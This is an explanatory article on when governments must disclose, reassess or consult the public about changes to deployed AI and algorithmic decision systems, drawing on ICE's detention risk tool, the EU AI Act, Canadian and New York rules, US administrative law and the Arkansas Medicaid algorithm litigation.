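# Disclosure obligations when governments change the behavior of deployed AI systems

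## How a government AI system changes after launch

Government agencies use AI systems to score benefit claims, set payments, recommend whom to detain and answer citizens' questions. Some are language models, which generate text. Others are statistical models or written rules that add up points. Most of the law and evidence on disclosure concerns these simpler systems.

Agencies rarely leave an AI system unchanged after launch. Staff correct errors, a new government sets new priorities, or a supplier replaces the underlying software. If the system then treats at least some cases differently, the agency has made a behavioral change and may owe someone an explanation. How large the change must be before the law requires an explanation varies by jurisdiction. A deployed system consists of the model in live use, its cut-offs, instructions and data sources, and the staff procedure around it, and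 an agency can change any of these without changing the others.

### The parts of a deployed system

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn facts about a case into an output. In a points-based tool, the weights are the points, such as two for a traffic offense and seven for a weapons charge. A language model has billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand. An agency usually changes them by retraining the model or moving to a newer one, though sometimes the supplier switches to a newer model and the agency finds out later.

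An agency can change the input data a model receives by adding a field, dropping one or filling it from a different database. It can change the cut-off score that sorts results into bands. If it lowers the cut-off by a point, some people move into a higher-risk band although nothing about them has changed. An agency can also delete an output option, which is one of the answers the system can produce.

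Systems built on language models have two further parts that can change. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Retrieval sources are documents that the software searches, giving the model what it finds to use in its answer. If a benefits office adds a line to its chatbot's system prompt forbidding estimates of entitlement, or replaces a guidance note in the document store with a stricter one, the model's weights stay the same. But a claimant who would have read last week that applying was worthwhile now gets a vaguer answer and may not apply.

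An agency can also change which staff may override the system's recommendations and how much paperwork an override requires. These changes alter outcomes even if the code stays the same.

### The Risk Classification Assessment

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people the government wants to deport, has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012. For many of these people, the law lets ICE choose between detention and release while an immigration court hears the case. Release depends on whether the person is dangerous and whether they are likely to attend hearings. The program scores danger and flight risk separately, then looks up the pair of scores in a grid to produce a recommendation for a supervisor, who makes the decision.

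ICE did not publish the method. Evans and Koulish (2020) published it in *Manipulating Risk*, using files they had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records. Getting the files took more than six years. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, responded to requests in 2014 for the scoring rules by saying it had no such records. It agreed to release them only after appeals and a federal lawsuit. Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received no documents showing any.

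The files show how successive versions would have treated a hypothetical person with a low flight-risk score and no record except two ordinary traffic offenses in the past five years. In 2013 each offense counted two points. The total of four fell in the low band for danger, and the grid gave "release." In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of that band from four to three, so the same four points meant medium danger and the grid left the decision to a supervisor. In February 2015 ICE cut the points for most traffic offenses to zero, which brought the person back to "release." In June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the grid's possible results.

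Not all of ICE's revisions before 2017 pushed toward detention. The January 2014 revision, for instance, stopped the tool from recommending detention for people with a high flight risk but a low danger score. Evans and Koulish report that headquarters told field offices the 2014 changes would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making, so that supervisors would need to override it less. This rationale is more troubling than the changes themselves, because the risk score was supposed to constrain those decisions. The February 2015 version followed new enforcement priorities and assigned 14 points to entering the country without authorization after January 1, 2014, when nine points were enough for a high flight risk. ICE also removed release on bond from the tool's recommendations.

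Before June 5, 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After ICE changed it that day, it did not recommend release "ever," according to Hausman (2025) in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. Hausman also reports that ICE made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and that more than nine in ten recommendations afterwards were for detention.

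The public found out a year later, when the news agency Reuters reported the change on June 20, 2018. An ICE spokesman confirmed it and noted that staff could override the tool, according to a passage of the report reprinted by the legal news site Above the Law (2018). VICE published another ICE statement saying that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, which is hard to reconcile with the released files, where bond recommendations stop in 2015. Above the Law also wrote, misleadingly, that the change had caused detentions to triple. The tripling concerned people with no criminal history, and at least in New York, ICE was by then arresting more of them.

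In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested records about the changes and the decisions that followed, and had to sue to get them. In February 2020 it used that data to file a second suit with the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group. This suit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, was a class action against the head of ICE's New York Field Office. David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, was the plaintiffs' expert and counted the office's decisions before and after the June 2017 change. Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein set out the counts in a May 2020 opinion, under the case's later name, *Velesaca v. Wolf*.

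| New York Field Office | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| All cases: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low danger and low flight risk: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low danger and low flight risk: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |

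Some published figures are looser than these and need correcting. NYCLU's case summary, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, gives a fall from 47 percent to 3 percent for low-risk people. The 47 percent includes people offered bond, but the 3 percent appears to leave them out. With them included in both figures, the fall was from 47 percent to just under 4 percent. Hellerstein wrote that the office had gone from releasing "upwards of 30%" of everyone it arrested to around 2 percent, but the counts for the earlier period give 29 percent.

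ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. A senior official swore that officers weighed each case. The official also swore that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a conviction or pending charge, and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. Hellerstein saw no sign that either pattern had shifted sharply around 2017, and held that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows." In a preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and barred the office from applying any release practice stricter than those in force before June 6, 2017.

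It is harder to say how much of the collapse the software caused. New York's release rate had already been falling from around 40 percent in 2013 and 2014, well above the average for the whole period before the change, and the plaintiffs alleged that the office had also adopted its own blanket policy in mid-2017. Hausman's later article comes closer to an answer by using a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a jump in outcomes at the date of the change, when little else is likely to have moved. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. ICE had also altered the flight-risk scores, so the estimate combines that effect with the effect of deleting an option. Still, halving releases is a large effect for a software edit, and the estimate is a much better guide to what the edit did than the raw New York figures.

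The override, which ICE's spokesman had offered as reassurance, did little to soften the change. Hausman found that before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time and its detention recommendations almost never. Afterwards they disagreed with the tool slightly more often, but supervisors reversed more of their decisions to release. The pattern lasted into fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when ICE released 3 percent of the 339,478 people the tool had marked for detention, according to an inspector general's finding reported in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*.

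Exposure did not restore the old release rates either. The parties settled in 2022. The settlement required ICE to consider release in every covered case, document each assessment and send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. In August 2025, Hellerstein found that the office had breached the settlement. Newsday reported that the office had released people in 0.8 percent of cases and set bond in 0.4 percent between March 2022 and February 2025.

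### Who needs to know, and when

An agency that discloses a change may be addressing the general public, the people whose cases the system handles, or the courts and auditors who check its work. One document will seldom serve all three. In 2017, a voter or journalist needed one plain sentence saying that ICE's tool would no longer recommend release. Someone in a county jail needs to know how the tool scored them and how to contest the result. When ICE detained Jose Velesaca, the lead plaintiff, it notified him that it would not set bond and that he could ask an immigration judge to review the decision. But according to Evans and Koulish, ICE kept the tool's output from detainees, their lawyers and even the judges reviewing the detention. Courts and auditors need records of individual cases with dates and outcomes, like the spreadsheet that was central to the New York case.

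If an agency discloses a change in advance, people can object while it can still alter course. A dated notice at the time of the change shows which version handled which case, so a person detained on June 6 can find out that the rules were different on June 4. After a failure, an account of what went wrong helps those harmed seek a remedy. ICE's disclosures about the 2017 change all came late, and ICE made most of them because a reporter asked or a court case forced it to. Even the plaintiffs' expert had to infer from the data that ICE had altered the tool "around" 2015 and "around" 2017. This kind of change is a silent update, meaning one that affects the system's behavior but that the agency does not disclose with a version and a date.

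Officials can have good reasons to change a system quickly and disclose little. Some changes correct errors. Evans and Koulish found an error that made ICE's tool wrongly place people with certain domestic violence charges under mandatory detention, and the people affected would not want ICE to hold a consultation before fixing it. Elected governments are also entitled to set new priorities, and a tool that still applies the previous government's priorities is arguably less democratic than an updated one. Publishing the exact weights of a fraud score may show people how to evade detection. A system can also change so often that announcing every adjustment would make the important ones harder to notice, or tempt staff to leave a bad rule in place to avoid the paperwork.

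These are fair points, but most of them concern when to disclose a change or how much detail to give. An agency can fix an error today and publish the fix tomorrow. It can keep its weights confidential and still tell people that it has deleted an option. In the New York case, ICE denied that there was a policy to announce, so it did not defend a quiet change of policy on any of these grounds.

### Registers, reasons and public comment

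Many of the obligations governments now have to the public when they change an AI system come from three traditions, two of them far older than AI. The newest is the algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses, with some facts about each. US federal agencies call theirs a use case inventory. A register mainly serves the general public, and readers can learn about changes from it only if someone keeps the entries up to date.

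Reason-giving is a public body's duty to explain a decision or policy change well enough for a court or citizen to test it. US agencies may change their policies, but the Supreme Court has held, in a passage that Hellerstein quoted, that an agency may not "depart from a prior policy sub silentio," meaning without acknowledging it. The duty also covers unwritten practices.

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule takes effect. US law normally requires this procedure for legislative rules, which create new rights or duties. Hellerstein treated a no-release policy as unlawful, at least when adopted without this procedure, but did not decide whether an edit to scoring software can itself be a legislative rule.

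## Which changes must be disclosed

When ICE removed "release" from its tool's possible results in 2017, the change was clearly not routine maintenance, but most changes are harder to classify. Agencies patch, retune and retrain their systems all the time, so lawmakers set a threshold. A behavioral change that crosses it is a material change, which the agency must disclose, consult on or respond to by reassessing the system.

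Many of these rules call for reassessment, which does not always lead to disclosure. The agency writes or revises an impact assessment, a documented study of the system's likely effects on people, but outsiders learn about the change only if the agency must publish the assessment.

### A benefits model and three changes

A fictional city makes the rules easier to compare. Its model scores 100,000 benefit claims a year from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that look more likely to contain an error or an overpayment. The model flags every claim that scores 0.80 or more. A caseworker then either reviews the claim, perhaps asking for payslips or a tenancy agreement, while the claimant waits for the money, or overrides the flag and pays at once.

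The city makes three changes to this arrangement. First, it lowers the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75, so claims that score in between now go to review. Some months later, it retrains the model on newer claims. The new version flags exactly as many claims as the old one, but not necessarily the same ones. It could clear a group of pensioners and flag an equal number of students instead. Finally, managers tell caseworkers to write a justification whenever they override a flag. The software stays the same, but busy caseworkers now have a reason to let flags stand.

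### The EU's exception for planned changes

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Before launch, the provider, usually the developer, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change after launch that was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another person or body makes such a change, they can become the provider and take on all of its duties.

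In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) considers a retailer that screens job applications with a high-risk system. If the retailer starts using the system for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the changes probably amount to a substantial modification, unless the first assessment anticipated all of them. Schnurr is less sure about more ordinary changes, such as retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist or moving to a newer underlying model, though any of these can alter who gets through. In June 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, was still drafting guidelines on the subject.

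The exception for planned changes is reasonable because a new assessment every year adds little but paperwork if the provider has described yearly retraining in advance and tested its effects. The Act makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn while in use. But providers write the plan themselves, and Schnurr points out that they can choose strategically how much to put in it. The city's supplier could declare at the outset that the cut-off may be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.90. Lowering it to 0.75, or even to 0.60, would then be a planned change. How well this protects claimants depends on whether the supplier tested the whole range or only the value it expected to use.

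A planned change to one system can also disrupt another that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses a model that scores patients' surgical risk. The model's provider recalibrates it, a kind of update the provider had declared beforehand, and the new version is more accurate for elderly patients. But two other models, one used for anesthesia advice and one for detecting complications on the ward, take the risk score as an input, and the new scores may fall outside the range their makers tested. A benefits office that passes its scores to a separate fraud team could have the same problem, even though neither the office nor the team would have made a substantial modification on its own.

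These obligations do not apply yet. The EU published its first major amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services in this group and gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Other parts of the Act already apply because its general application date remained August 2, 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

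A second threshold applies to systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempted these systems unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs," but it required providers and users of systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The 2026 amendment clarified which systems qualify for this grace period. A city that launches its model before the rules begin therefore has some reason to describe later changes as minor.

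### Function in Canada, outcome in New York

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, now in force, covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department must complete an impact assessment before launch, publish the results, and then update the assessment on a schedule, "including when the functionality or scope of the automated decision system changes." Because departments must publish the results, a reassessment in Canada should leave a public record, which the EU's conformity assessment need not do.

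Read literally, this wording covers nearly any change in what a system does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* narrows it by calling for a new assessment after "significant modifications," such as an upgrade to the system's analytical capabilities, a change in the population of clients affected, or use of the system for a different service. The guide excludes security patches, regular maintenance, a move to another host, and retraining "that does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning" of the system. It gives these examples to show when a system built before April 2020 comes under the directive, but they are also the best indication of what "significant" means for newer systems. A government review of the directive, *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, proposed requiring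 departments to approve the updated assessment as well as write it.

New York State tied its duty more closely to a change's effect on people. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503*, agencies had to conduct an impact assessment before "any material change" to an automated tool that "may change the outcome or effect of such tool." They had to repeat the assessment every two years even without a material change, and stop using the tool if an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes. A companion section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 504*, required agencies to post each assessment online. They could redact information about fraud-detection technology, but had to publish an explanation of how they had decided to do so.

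None of this ever bound an agency. The original law, the LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, imposed the duty on state agencies. Amendments signed on February 14, 2025 removed it, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. In December 2025, a new law restored the duty and extended it to every government agency in the state, expressly including cities under the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 501* (2025). It was due to take effect on December 12, 2026, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026), which Hochul signed on February 13, 2026, repealed the whole article.

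Anyone looking up the New York rule could easily miss its repeal, because Public.Law's copy of the section, last modified two weeks after the signing, still presents it as valid until July 2028. The remaining requirements are narrower. Agencies must publish yearly lists of the automated tools they use in hiring and other personnel decisions, and the state keeps an inventory of its AI systems. A city's benefits model would appear in neither, since the lists concern employment and the inventory covers state agencies.

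### The federal memo and its reassessment schedules

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI," meaning AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. According to the National Law Review's summary, agencies must complete impact assessments "before and throughout deployment." FairNow, a compliance company, lists "reassessment schedules" among the things an assessment must document. Both phrases concern timing, and neither identifies a kind of change that would bring the next assessment forward.

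The advantage of a schedule is that the agency reviews the system again without anyone first deciding whether a change is material, but the review may come long after the change. If the city reassessed every January and lowered its cut-off in February, the new cut-off would apply to claimants for eleven months before the next assessment. The memo requires agencies to monitor performance and adverse impacts between assessments, but it also tells them to keep safeguards "proportionate to the anticipated risk," which leaves room for infrequent checks.

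The public sees only part of the result. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, along with any waivers from the minimum safeguards and the reasons for them. OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public," so a claimant could not rely on it alone to challenge a missed reassessment.

### Three triggers with different duties

The official rules mostly use one threshold and attach one substantial duty to it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three triggers, each with its own duty. The paper addresses companies that sell access to language models, and it scores nine of them on how well they disclose changes. Its complaint is that legal terms like "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with a measurable threshold, so an organization can classify its own changes more or less as it likes.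 This applies to governments too.

A capability trigger concerns what the model can or will do. It applies if an update moves the model's results on standard tests beyond a chosen threshold, significantly changes which requests it refuses, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The company must then fully re-evaluate the model, and regulators may need to reconsider its legal classification.

Under a drift trigger, the company sends a large, fixed set of prompts to the model and compares the answers over time. If the answers change by more than a calibrated limit, the company must update its documentation. This can reveal a change even if the model's public name has stayed the same.

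A component trigger requires the company to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to the system prompt, the retrieval sources, the safety filters, the tools the model may use or certain other parts around the model. It requires no measurement. This is the most useful of the three ideas for governments, because many of the changes that affect the public happen outside the model's weights, and a log entry takes little enough effort to require every time.

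Abraham and Bucknall say the numbers in the proposal are only illustrations, and they leave open which behaviors matter enough to measure. A benefits office would also need different tests. Instead of using prompts, the city could run a fixed sample of past claims through the old and new versions of the model. It could treat a jump in wrongly flagged claims as a capability trigger, and a large change in which claims are flagged as drift.

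### Which change slips through

The Canadian directive and the OMB memo cover only national agencies, and New York's duty is no longer in force. The table applies each rule as if it were in force and covered the fictional city.

| Rule | Cut-off lowered to 0.75 | Retrained, same number of flags | Overrides need a justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear; no if planned | Unclear; no if planned | Probably not |
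| Canada's directive | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York's repealed duty | Yes, if material | Arguable | Probably not |
| M-25-21 | At the next reassessment | At the next reassessment | Perhaps through monitoring |
| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | Yes, as a component; perhaps also as drift | Only if drift passes the limit | No |

New York's wording covers the lower cut-off most clearly. Some claims that used to go straight to payment now go to review, which is a change of outcome on any ordinary reading, although the city could dispute whether it is "material." Canada's rule probably covers it too, since the system now performs differently for part of the population, but the city could reply that the model's analysis is unchanged and that it scores the same people. Under the EU Act, a lawyer would have to show that the new cut-off affected accuracy or another requirement,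 and would fail if the provider had planned for the change. Abraham and Bucknall's list of components omits score cut-offs but includes the policies that route requests within a system, and a cut-off routes claims in much the same way.

The retraining is easier to miss. An official who compares the annual totals will see no difference and could reasonably conclude that the system's functioning has not changed significantly, which is enough for Canada's exemption. A student whom the new version flags would disagree, and would have a better argument under New York's rule because it referred to outcomes. But that rule did not specify whether an agency should count outcomes in total or person by person. The drift trigger works only if the city compares individual claims. A component trigger does not help, because retraining alters the model itself and the list covers the parts around it.

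Almost no rule covers the new duty to justify overrides, because of how the rules define what they regulate. New York's law defined a tool as "any software" of certain kinds. Canada's directive defines a system as "any technology" that assists or replaces human judgment. OMB applies its requirements to functions that implement or rely on AI. A memo to caseworkers is none of these. New York also required "meaningful human review," but defined it by the reviewer's training and authority to alter the decision, and the caseworkers in the example keep both. The EU Act comes somewhat closer because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it still defines a substantial modification as a change to the AI system.

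That gap matters because ICE officers used to override most of their tool's release recommendations, so a rule that made overrides harder could have altered more outcomes than many software edits. One argument for leaving staff instructions out is that offices issue them constantly and most have nothing to do with an algorithm. A narrower rule could cover only instructions about when and how staff may depart from a system's output. It would have covered this change but not the rest of the staff manual.

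### Low and high thresholds

A low threshold can produce many notices and delay corrections, since the city might save up small fixes for one large release. Complaints about burden can also influence legislators. The sponsor's memo for New York's 2025 amendments cited concerns that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical account of the law. The legislature removed the assessment duty entirely, though it could have limited the duty to larger changes. The negotiations left little public record, so it is hard to say how much these concerns explain the repeals.

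If the threshold for disclosure is high, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose the city lowers its cut-off by 0.01 every two months. No single step looks material, but after five steps the cut-off is 0.75 and the city has told nobody. This can happen without the city intending to hide anything, especially if different managers approve the steps. One solution is to compare each new version with the last one the agency assessed, rather than with the one it replaces. The EU rule comes close to this, because the initial conformity assessment is the reference point. New York's repeat assessment every two years would also have caught the accumulated change eventually, but perhaps long after most of the affected claimants had been through a review.

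A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, and the US Federal Reserve has a materiality threshold for the models it uses to stress-test banks. But Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may game such a threshold by tuning their models to do well on the reference tests while behavior drifts elsewhere. The city could easily do the same if the law counted only the total number of flags. Staff could retrain the model and then adjust the cut-off until the total matched last year's, even if the model now flagged many different claimants. The flip rate, the share of cases that get a different output from the new version than from the old one, is harder to game because it counts both added and removed flags instead of letting them cancel out. It can still miss a change concentrated in a small group. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders run private ones,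 but concede that neither would completely solve the problem.

Because logging a change takes less work than assessing it, the most workable arrangement would have the agency log every behavioral change, including changes to the override procedure, but write a new assessment only once the combined effect of changes since the last one had passed a threshold. The log would also help with a weakness in all the official rules, under which the agency or its supplier usually makes the first judgment about whether its own change is large enough to count. If the log includes the changes that staff judged too small for a new assessment, with their reasons, an auditor can at least find and question those decisions.

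## When the law requires public consultation before a change

Public consultation takes place before an agency decides to make a change, when outsiders can still stop or improve it. Agencies usually log changes and assess their effects after that decision. In the United States, the duty to consult comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules. States have their own acts, and disabled people in Arkansas used that state's act to get a government algorithm banned for several months. Congress wrote the federal act before agencies used software, so judges have to decide whether changing a model counts as changing a rule.

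### From proposal to court review

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015) sets out the federal procedure. An agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, ordinarily in the Federal Register. Anyone may then submit data, views or arguments, and the agency must consider and respond to significant comments. When it issues the final rule, it includes a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but the Medicare statute requires 60 days and Arkansas law requires 30 days' notice.

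People harmed by the rule can then go to court. A judge can strike it down because the agency skipped a required step, or because the rule is "arbitrary and capricious," which roughly means that the agency did not think it through. Public comments make the second argument easier to win. If a disability group writes that a new care formula ignores people who need turning at night, and the agency never replies, the group's lawyers can show the judge that the agency knew about the problem and did not address it. An agency that lawfully skips the comment stage still faces this review, and the law firm Sidley (2025) warns that it may fare worse because it has not heard from the public first.

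### Exceptions an agency could use

Suppose a federal agency ran the fictional city's benefits model and wanted to lower the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75 without consulting the public. The APA contains several exceptions the agency could invoke.

The agency could call the new cut-off an interpretive rule, which tells the public how an agency reads a law it administers. This would be hard to defend, because no reading of a statute about overpayments yields the number 0.75. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument. The department had a regulation requiring sturdy enclosures for dangerous animals, and it claimed that an eight-foot minimum fence height was only an interpretation of that regulation.

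A general statement of policy announces how an agency plans to use its discretion and leaves staff free to depart from it. To argue that its change fits this description, the agency would point out that caseworkers can override a flag. The strength of that argument depends on whether they do so in practice. Officers using the immigration detention tool overrode it almost only when it recommended release, so they treated those recommendations as advice and its other recommendations as close to binding.

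The exemption for rules of agency procedure suits the cut-off better, because a flag sends a claim to review, which delays payment but doesn't change the claimant's entitlement. The agency can also claim good cause if comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." That exception fits an urgent correction, such as a fix for an error that is wrongly stopping payments, much better than a planned change of policy.

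The APA's widest exemption, which an agency can use without any argument about models, covers matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts." That includes most of the systems that decide who gets help from the government. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) voluntarily gave up this exemption in 1971 and told its staff to use the good cause exception "sparingly." It withdrew both commitments on March 3, 2025, with immediate effect. HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) says the old policy imposed costs and made it harder to adapt quickly. It also says the old policy was contrary to the APA's text, citing *Perez*. This is a poor reading of *Perez*, which limits what courts may demand of agencies and repeats that agencies are "free to grant additional procedural rights."

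HHS must still consult the public where another statute requires it, as the Medicare statute does for many changes. State agencies that run Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, follow their own states' procedural acts. The programs that lose mandatory consultation are mostly federal benefit and grant programs with no consultation requirement of their own.

### When a changed model is a changed rule

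The APA defines a rule as a statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. A formula that will decide next year's claims easily meets this definition. It is harder to tell whether the formula is a legislative rule, the kind that requires public comment. Under *Perez*, the answer depends partly on how the agency originally adopted the formula.

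The case concerned whether mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The Department of Labor said in 1999 and 2001 that they were, took the opposite view in 2006 under new regulations, and reversed itself again in 2010, all without inviting public comment. A trade association argued that such a large reversal had in effect amended the regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. The Court reasoned that an agency must use the same procedure to amend a rule as it used to issue it, so if the first interpretation needed no public comment, neither did the next one. The Court acknowledged that consultation might be wise policy, but left that decision to Congress and the agencies.

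This gives agencies an awkward incentive to keep a model's formula in internal guidance. If the formula properly belongs there, the agency can revise it whenever it likes, while a formula that went through public comment has to go through it again to be changed. But *Perez* does not protect a formula that should have gone through comment in the first place. The Court did not decide whether the 2010 document was really a legislative rule, because the trade association had waived that argument. Someone challenging a changed model would want to make that argument from the start.

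Whether a change requires consultation also depends on the regulation's wording. If the regulation lists every weight and the 0.80 cut-off, changing any of them amends it. If it states only that a statistical model selects claims for review, the agency can retrain the model every month without amending the regulation. A claimant would then have to persuade a judge that the model itself is the rule. This is easiest when the model's output decides the case and staff cannot override it, as happened in Arkansas.

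### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home with eating, dressing and using the bathroom. Nurses from the state's Department of Human Services used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help to award. From 2013, they went through more than 280 questions before deciding. In January 2016, the department merged two programs into one, called ARChoices, and gave the decision to an algorithm. The nurses still asked the questions, but the algorithm used a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who later sued.

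The change had some justification. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal government had approved the merged program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and nurses using their own judgment can treat similar people differently. But the department understood its own system poorly. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, department officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could, and the department admitted losing the data behind the hours it had set for each group. During the litigation, advocates also found that the company implementing the tool had made a mistake in it, The Markup (2020) reported.

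Of the people assessed by May 2016, 47 percent lost hours, 43 percent gained hours and 10 percent saw no change, according to Legal Aid figures reported by Davis (2018) in *Judge*. Legal Aid put the number who lost hours at about 4,000, which looks too high for May 2016 because it applies the 47 percent to everyone in the program, and the new system had been running for only five months. The department released no figures on the size of the cuts. The people who sued said theirs averaged 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing treatments, and said they were more likely to fall, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage.

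In January 2017 seven beneficiaries, including Bradley Ledgerwood, challenged how the department had adopted the algorithm. They could have appealed individually, but Tech Policy Press points out that a successful appeal restores one person's hours without changing the algorithm. The department had published a notice of rulemaking in late 2015 and taken comments on it. The beneficiaries argued that the notice never disclosed that an algorithm would replace the nurses.

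Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017, finding that the plaintiffs would probably win their claim that the notice was inadequate and that money could not repair the harm. The algorithm continued to set hours for everyone else until May 14, 2018, when Griffen ruled that the notice had omitted the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it had "properly promulgated" a rule.

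The department responded within days with an emergency rule containing the same method. Arkansas law lets agencies adopt such rules for up to 120 days without public notice if there is an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires it. The department said that without the algorithm it had no approved way to award hours, so it could not admit new people or reassess people yearly. Legal Aid replied that nurses could do what they had done before 2016. Griffen wrote that the situation was an emergency "only because DHS chose to call it that," blocked the emergency rule and held the department in contempt.

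In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the department had followed the steps for an emergency rule, so it had "properly promulgated" the method as the order required, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Chief Justice Kemp (2019), in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, dissented, noting that the official who signed the justification had testified to knowing of no facts that showed an imminent peril. The dissent is more persuasive about the emergency itself, but the majority was deciding only whether the department had disobeyed the exact words of the order. If the order had said "after notice and public comment", the majority would have had much less room to rule for the department.

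By then the department had done what Griffen originally asked. It took comments, held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule that included the algorithm, and Griffen lifted the ban on October 8, 2018. Disabled people told legislators that the algorithm had left them with too little care. Both public health committees recommended against the rule, but the panel reviewing it allowed it to proceed. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the panel's chairman nevertheless told the witnesses that the method "is not the system we want serving the needs of Arkansans with disabilities." In January 2019 the department switched to another method, though it is unclear how much the testimony influenced that decision. The new method also drew complaints, and Legal Aid soon heard from about 30 people whom the department had removed from the program.

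### A Medicare formula in a spreadsheet

A few weeks after the last Arkansas ruling, the US Supreme Court decided *Azar v. Allina Health Services*, which concerned a payment formula rather than an algorithm that assesses individuals. Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, pays extra to hospitals that treat many poor patients. The amount depends partly on the Medicare fraction, the share of a hospital's Medicare patients who have low incomes. Courthouse News reported that in 2014 the agency that runs Medicare posted a spreadsheet of fractions for about 3,500 hospitals, with a note that the denominator now included patients in Part C, the private Medicare plans. Part C patients tend to be better off, so including them lowered many hospitals' fractions and payments. The agency had tried to adopt the same policy through a formal rule in 2004, but a court threw the rule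 out.

The hospitals won *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) by seven votes to one. Medicare's statute requires public comment before the agency sets or alters a "substantive legal standard" for benefits, payment or eligibility, whether in a rule, a requirement or a policy statement. The government argued that the statute exempted interpretive rules, as the APA does. According to Justia, the majority disagreed because the statute expressly covers some statements of policy, which the APA exempts, so Congress could not have meant the two laws to match.

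*Allina* and *Perez* reach opposite results without conflicting, because they apply different statutes. Whether a federal agency must consult the public before changing a line of code could therefore depend on which government program the code serves. *Allina* is also the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a silent change to a government formula, and the agency lost even though it had posted the new numbers publicly online.

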